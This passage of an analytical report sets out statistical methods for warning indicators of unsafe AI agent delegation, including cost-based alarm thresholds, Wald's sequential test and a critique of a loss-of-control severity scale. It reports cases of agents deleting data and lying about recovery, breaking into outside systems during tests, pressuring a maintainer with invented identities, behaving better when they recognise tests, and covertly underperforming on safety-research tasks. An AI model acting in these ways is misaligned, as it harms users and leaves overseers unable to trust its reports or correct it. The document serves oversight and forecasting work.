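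The ordinary average can favour both trajectories at once. If one indicator favours trajectory A by 4 to 1 and another favours B by 4 to 1, the evidence is balanced. But the ratios for A over B are 4 and 0.25, which average about 2.1 in A's favour, and the ratios for B over A give the same average in B's favour. The geometric mean (the square root of the product of two ratios, or the cube root of the product of three) is 1 in both directions. It is also never larger than the ordinary average, so it keeps the guarantee that Vovk and Wang prove.

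The analyst can correct for this in a spreadsheet. Before any data arrive, the analyst notes which single event could most easily move each indicator, and groups the indicators that share an event. The analyst then takes the geometric mean within each group and multiplies across groups, so that each cause counts only once. The result is too cautious if the indicators in a group are partly independent, so the analyst also multiplies all the indicators together as if they were independent. If the two results differ widely, the conclusion depends on how much the indicators overlap.

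### A set of seven indicators

The set below combines measures of autonomy and harm. The probabilities are illustrative, and the last column shows invented data for one year. All seven events would have to happen within that year.

| Common cause | Indicator | Supervised growth | Safe delegation | Unsafe delegation | Retreat | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product settings | Auto-approval at equal experience rises ten points | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Yes |
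| Product settings | Longest 0.1% of turns grow by half | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Firms' rules | Large firms bring back human approval | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | No |
| Firms' staffing | Spending on reviewing agents' work keeps pace with use | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | No |
| Model reliability | Companies' losses per unit of use rise by half | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Model reliability | Blocked actions per million attempts rise by half | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
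| Model reliability | Test failure rates, weighted by use, rise by half | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |

The last three indicators form a group because one unreliable model could raise all of them. The list includes the spending indicator because no other indicator is at its most likely under supervised growth.

For unsafe delegation, the reliability group scores 0.63, the cube root of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70, where 0.70 is the probability that test failure rates would not rise by half. Multiplying the scores of all four groups gives 0.30. The same steps give 0.14 for safe delegation, 0.02 for supervised growth and 0.004 for retreat. If the four trajectories started out equally likely, dividing each score by the total makes unsafe delegation 64% likely and safe delegation 31%. Treating all seven indicators as independent would have made unsafe delegation 93% likely.

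The next table varies the guesses. Each cell gives the probability of safe delegation, then of unsafe delegation.

| Assumption | One vote per cause | All seven independent |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 31%, 64% | 6%, 93% |
| Rises in losses and in blocked actions are twice as likely under safe delegation | 42%, 54% | 21%, 78% |
| Firms are twice as likely to bring back approval under unsafe delegation | 43%, 50% | 11%, 88% |
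| Both changes | 54%, 40% | 32%, 67% |
| Unsafe delegation starts at 10% and the others at 30% each | 54%, 37% | 17%, 82% |

The combined probability of supervised growth and retreat never exceeds 9%, so this invented year is good evidence that autonomy is rising fast. It doesn't settle whether the delegation is safe, because when indicators that share a cause are counted once, the most likely trajectory changes in two of the five rows, and nobody could show that the original guesses are better than those alternatives. The team should spend its next month estimating how often losses would rise by half even if agents were becoming more reliable.

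### Thresholds from costs

Whether 64% justifies an alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. Suppose that unsafe delegation would do $400 million of harm, and that an audit programme would cost $20 million and prevent a fifth of the harm, or $80 million. If p is the probability of unsafe delegation, audits are worthwhile when p × 80 is more than 20. In general,

act if p > cost of acting / loss avoided.

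The threshold for audits is therefore 25%. The loss avoided is only the harm that audits would prevent, so dividing by the full $400 million would give a threshold of 5% and far too many alarms.

A stronger measure, such as suspending all payments that agents make without approval, might cost $120 million and prevent $160 million of harm, so its threshold is 75%. In the table of varied guesses, the probability of unsafe delegation is above 25% in every cell, so the regulator can order audits without resolving the dispute about the probabilities. The probability passes 75% only when the analyst treats all seven indicators as independent, a mistake that would lead the regulator to suspend payments without enough evidence.

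False alarms can have a further cost, because people may ignore the next warning. If F is that extra cost, the threshold becomes

p > (cost of acting + F) / (loss avoided + F).

With F at $10 million, the threshold for audits rises from 25% to 33%, which every cell still passes.

These thresholds also determine how much evidence a regulator needs before acting. A regulator who starts at a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) needs a combined likelihood ratio of 3 to reach the 25% threshold for ordering audits (1 to 3), and 27 to reach the 75% threshold for suspending payments (3 to 1). A single alarm level for both responses would trigger audits too late or suspensions too early.

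### Wald's sequential test

If evidence arrives every quarter, someone also has to decide when to stop waiting. The US Navy had this problem during the Second World War, when it compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method set the number of rounds in advance, at perhaps 1,000. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Navy captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer much sooner. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

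In Wald's test, the analyst multiplies the likelihood ratios as they arrive and after each one chooses between three actions: accept A, accept B, or keep watching. If α is the tolerable chance of accepting A when B is true, and β the tolerable chance of the opposite error, the limits are approximately

accept A at (1 − β) / α or above; accept B at β / (1 − α) or below.

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 19 to 1 (0.95/0.05) and 1 to 19. If every quarter gives a ratio of 2 in favour of A, the product goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. It passes 19 in the fifth quarter, and the test ends there.

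Five quarters is the minimum with such an indicator, and the wait is usually longer because some quarters' evidence favors the wrong trajectory. Suppose the indicator appears in two-thirds of quarters under A and one-third under B. Each quarter then gives a ratio of 2 or ½, and reaching a verdict takes 14 quarters on average, or three and a half years. If the analyst tolerates 20% errors, the limits narrow to 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, and the average wait drops to less than four quarters.

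Successive quarters, like indicators, can share a cause. An unreliable model that companies adopted in January will still cause losses in June. If that overlap cuts each quarter's ratio from 2 to 1.3, it takes 12 bad quarters in a row to pass 19 to 1.

Wald's limits allow for repeated checking, which ordinary significance tests don't. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, examined heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London. The hospital had suspended them in 2000 amid concern about rising deaths, and newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. Of all 371 patients since 1986, 79 had died within 30 days, or 21%, against a benchmark of 15%. The researchers applied seven alarm rules to the same series:

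| Rule | First alarm, at operation | Alarm at the end? | Chance of a false alarm at some point in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate differs significantly from 15% | 16 | Yes | 17% |
| Death rate significantly above 20% | 19 | No | 28% |
| Wald's test of 20% against 15% | 56 | Yes | 5% |
| Cumulative-sum chart | 57 | Yes | 11% |
| Risk-adjusted chart | 104, for a *fall* in deaths | No | 25% |
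| Eight deaths in ten operations | 230 | No | 0.2% |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | No | 2.3% |

The first rule is a standard test with a 5% error rate, but repeating it after every operation raised the chance of a false alarm to 17%. Over an endless series, the chance would reach 100%. Poloniecki and colleagues also note that nobody can calculate the false alarm rate if someone chooses the rule after seeing the deaths. A critic and a defender of the hospital could each have found support among the seven rules. The same would happen with agents if people chose the alarm rule after a summer with many incidents.

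Wald's test includes no way to revise a verdict. Trajectories can change, and unsafe delegation may well turn into retreat, so an analyst who uses the test should restart it after each verdict.

### Lead time

The time spent gathering evidence adds to every other delay. The audit law in the earlier example already needed 24 months: two for the figures, ten to pass the law and twelve for auditors to get ready. If legislators first wait five quarters (15 months) for the odds to reach 19 to 1, audits begin 39 months after the first sign.

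Legislators could save time by starting the steps that take little work, such as drafting, on weaker evidence. Two quarters with a ratio of 2 each give odds of 4 to 1, and those figures are available by month 8. If drafting starts then, the law is ready to pass in month 18, just after the odds reach 19 to 1 in month 17, and audits begin in month 30. If the evidence reverses in the meantime, legislators lose only the work they put into the draft.

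Auto-approval would probably rise first, but it can't separate safe from unsafe delegation. The survey of losses can make that distinction, but its results come last. Of the seven indicators, only test failure rates are both early and relevant to safety, and their ratio for safe versus unsafe delegation is just 3. An alarm about fast-rising autonomy could therefore come in time for most decisions, but an alarm about its safety will probably come late.

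### The Institute for Security and Technology's framework

The best-known warning system for AI agents has no probabilities. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the methods of Cold War warning intelligence to the danger that operators lose the ability to stop or correct an AI system. Their February paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven indicators:

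- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the operator doesn't share
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access to outside networks
- goal misgeneralisation, meaning competent pursuit of a goal that fitted training but not the new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

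Observations of these behaviours feed into a scale of severity:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different deployments; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication |
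| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work and harm occurs at scale |

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven indicators had already appeared by the time they published. Some definitions were so broad that this was almost inevitable. Goal misgeneralisation, for example, covers coding assistants that write insecure code. None of their eleven documented cases is labelled unauthorised resource acquisition, but one describes GPT-4 hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA, which fits their definition.

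Each of these behaviours has already appeared, so its probability is 1 under all four trajectories, every likelihood ratio is 1, and its mere presence can no longer distinguish between them. Levels 0 and 1 were also ruled out from the start, because one of the documented cases, the Replit deletion of 2025, happened in real use.

How often the behaviours occur, how much damage they do and whether corrections work could still distinguish the trajectories. The upper levels include all three, but they don't quantify them or measure use. In the earlier invented example of safe delegation, use grew 20-fold and harmful incidents grew sixfold, while each action became much safer. That increase in incidents could change their classification from sporadic to widespread and raise the level, even though delegation was going well.

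The criteria also leave raters a lot of freedom because many are joined by "and/or". In the Replit case, the agent created over 4,000 fake user records after the deletion and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues label this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, but take no position on the current level. The case fits Level 4 because it involves concealment, measurable harm and three indicators at once, yet it was a single incident, which suggests Level 2. The three labels largely describe one act, a cover-up, so counting them as three signs repeats the mistake of multiplying five consequences of one default setting.

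In August, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached real systems during tests, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the incidents at Level 2. The most serious was the malicious-code attempt in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which the agent also invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. The paper found three indicators in that attempt, which would allow Level 4 if the criteria were read literally. Level 2 seems sensible because the attempt failed and did no harm, but it doesn't follow from the written criteria. Before governments rely on the scale, several people should rate the same 20 cases separately to see whether they agree.

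*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) grades events by how severe and lasting the harm is. Its lowest degree, "deviation", covers harm below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. Raters would probably agree more often using this scale, but it gives little early warning, because all the incidents of summer 2026 would probably count as deviations.

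The institute's framework is more useful for coordinating a response than for forecasting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare it with Britain's terrorism threat levels, which guide how much protection security staff put in place without predicting an attack. If a minister, a developer and an insurer share one scale, they can agree beforehand what each will do at Level 3. The researchers have left those responses for later publications, and they acknowledge that the systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4.

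The August analysis also contains material for two better indicators. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them, about one in 23,500, its models reached the systems of outside organisations without permission. Unlike a level, this rate has a denominator, so Anthropic could track it by repeating the review every six months. The Institute for Security and Technology also noticed that in every incident some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. The share of test runs that meet all three conditions would change before the number of incidents did.

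People still disagree about what these incidents are evidence of. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that AI safety researchers have mostly seen them as an alignment crisis, and look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's. Counting attempted break-ins could help settle this. Closing the routes to the internet should stop successful break-ins whether the problem was mostly weak containment or the agents' goals, so counting only successes would not distinguish the two. Agents should seldom try to get around the new barriers if the problem was mostly weak containment, but should keep trying if it was their goals.

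### Why indicators stop working

Even a good indicator loses value once people have a reason to influence it. Suppose a regulator orders audits whenever a company's blocked actions per million attempts rise by half. The company can avoid an audit by loosening its rules to block fewer actions. The indicator would then fall as the danger rose, and an analyst using last year's likelihood ratio would update in the wrong direction.

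Companies also choose which figures to publish. If a developer releases its auto-approval figures only in years when they look reassuring, a missing figure is weak evidence that that year's figure was not reassuring. A regulator can reduce selective publication by requiring figures on a fixed date and having an outsider check a random sample of the logs. A customer survey is a useful second source because the developer doesn't control it. If the survey results and the developer's figures used to rise and fall together but no longer do, what one of them measures has probably changed.

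Some indicators become less informative even when no one tries to influence them. Turn length will mean little if most work moves to agents that work overnight, because they have no "turns" to time. Companies quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what agents can do. Fewer reported break-ins in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that agents behave better.

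Test results can improve simply because models get better at recognising tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite 2025 research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2% when it does, going from recognising 20% of tests to recognising 60% lowers its measured failure rate from 8.4% to 5.2%, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Models can also treat different kinds of work differently. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on matched coding tasks when they were framed as safety research instead of capabilities research, and didn't say so. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing.

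### Rules for keeping the set useful

Before each year starts, the team should publish a dated file listing each indicator's exact wording, source, threshold, deadline, common-cause group and probability under each trajectory. The file should also fix the alarm thresholds and the action that each alarm triggers. For incidents, the team should adopt a definition that others use. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an incident as an occurrence in which "one or more" agents take significant actions that compromise the operator's limits, when neither the operator nor an attacker told them to. Under that definition, a break-in by 700 coordinated agents is one incident. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions isn't counted, so the team would need to count such attacks separately.

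The file also needs a rule for missing data. If a source publishes nothing by the deadline, the team should leave the indicator out of that year's calculation, unless they wrote down beforehand how likely a missed deadline was under each trajectory.

Scoring should punish overconfidence. One suitable score is the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the team gave to the true trajectory divided by its starting probability. Take the invented year, in which each trajectory started at 25%:

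| Method | Score if delegation proves unsafe | Score if it proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per cause | +1.4 bits | +0.3 bits |
| All seven independent | +1.9 bits | −2.0 bits |

Treating the indicators as independent gains half a bit if the favoured trajectory is right and loses more than two bits if it's wrong. The team won't know the true trajectory until the end of 2029, and even then it will have only one outcome to score. Until then, it can score its forecasts of the indicators. For example, starting from equal odds on the trajectories, the forecast was a 19% chance that test failure rates would rise by half. Forecasting seven indicators each year for five years gives 35 such forecasts, which is enough to reveal gross overconfidence but not small errors.

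Revisions should happen once a year on a fixed date, and never because an alarm has just sounded or is about to. When a definition changes, the team should run the old and new versions side by side for a year and leave past alarms and scores unchanged. Otherwise the revisions themselves will improve the track record, as happened when a revision of the US Leading Economic Index removed two false signals from its history.

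An indicator should leave the set when any of these is true:

- Its event has become almost certain, or almost impossible, under every trajectory.
- Neither its appearance nor its absence would favour any trajectory over another by more than 1.5 to 1.
- Its source has missed two deadlines in a row.
- An audit finds that a company has moved the number without changing the behaviour it stands for.

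The institute's seven behaviours would fail the first test as yes-or-no items, but the team could reinstate them as rates with thresholds. The team should keep a separate list of retired indicators, with the date and reason for each removal, so that nobody reinstates one after a dramatic incident without addressing the problem that led to its removal.
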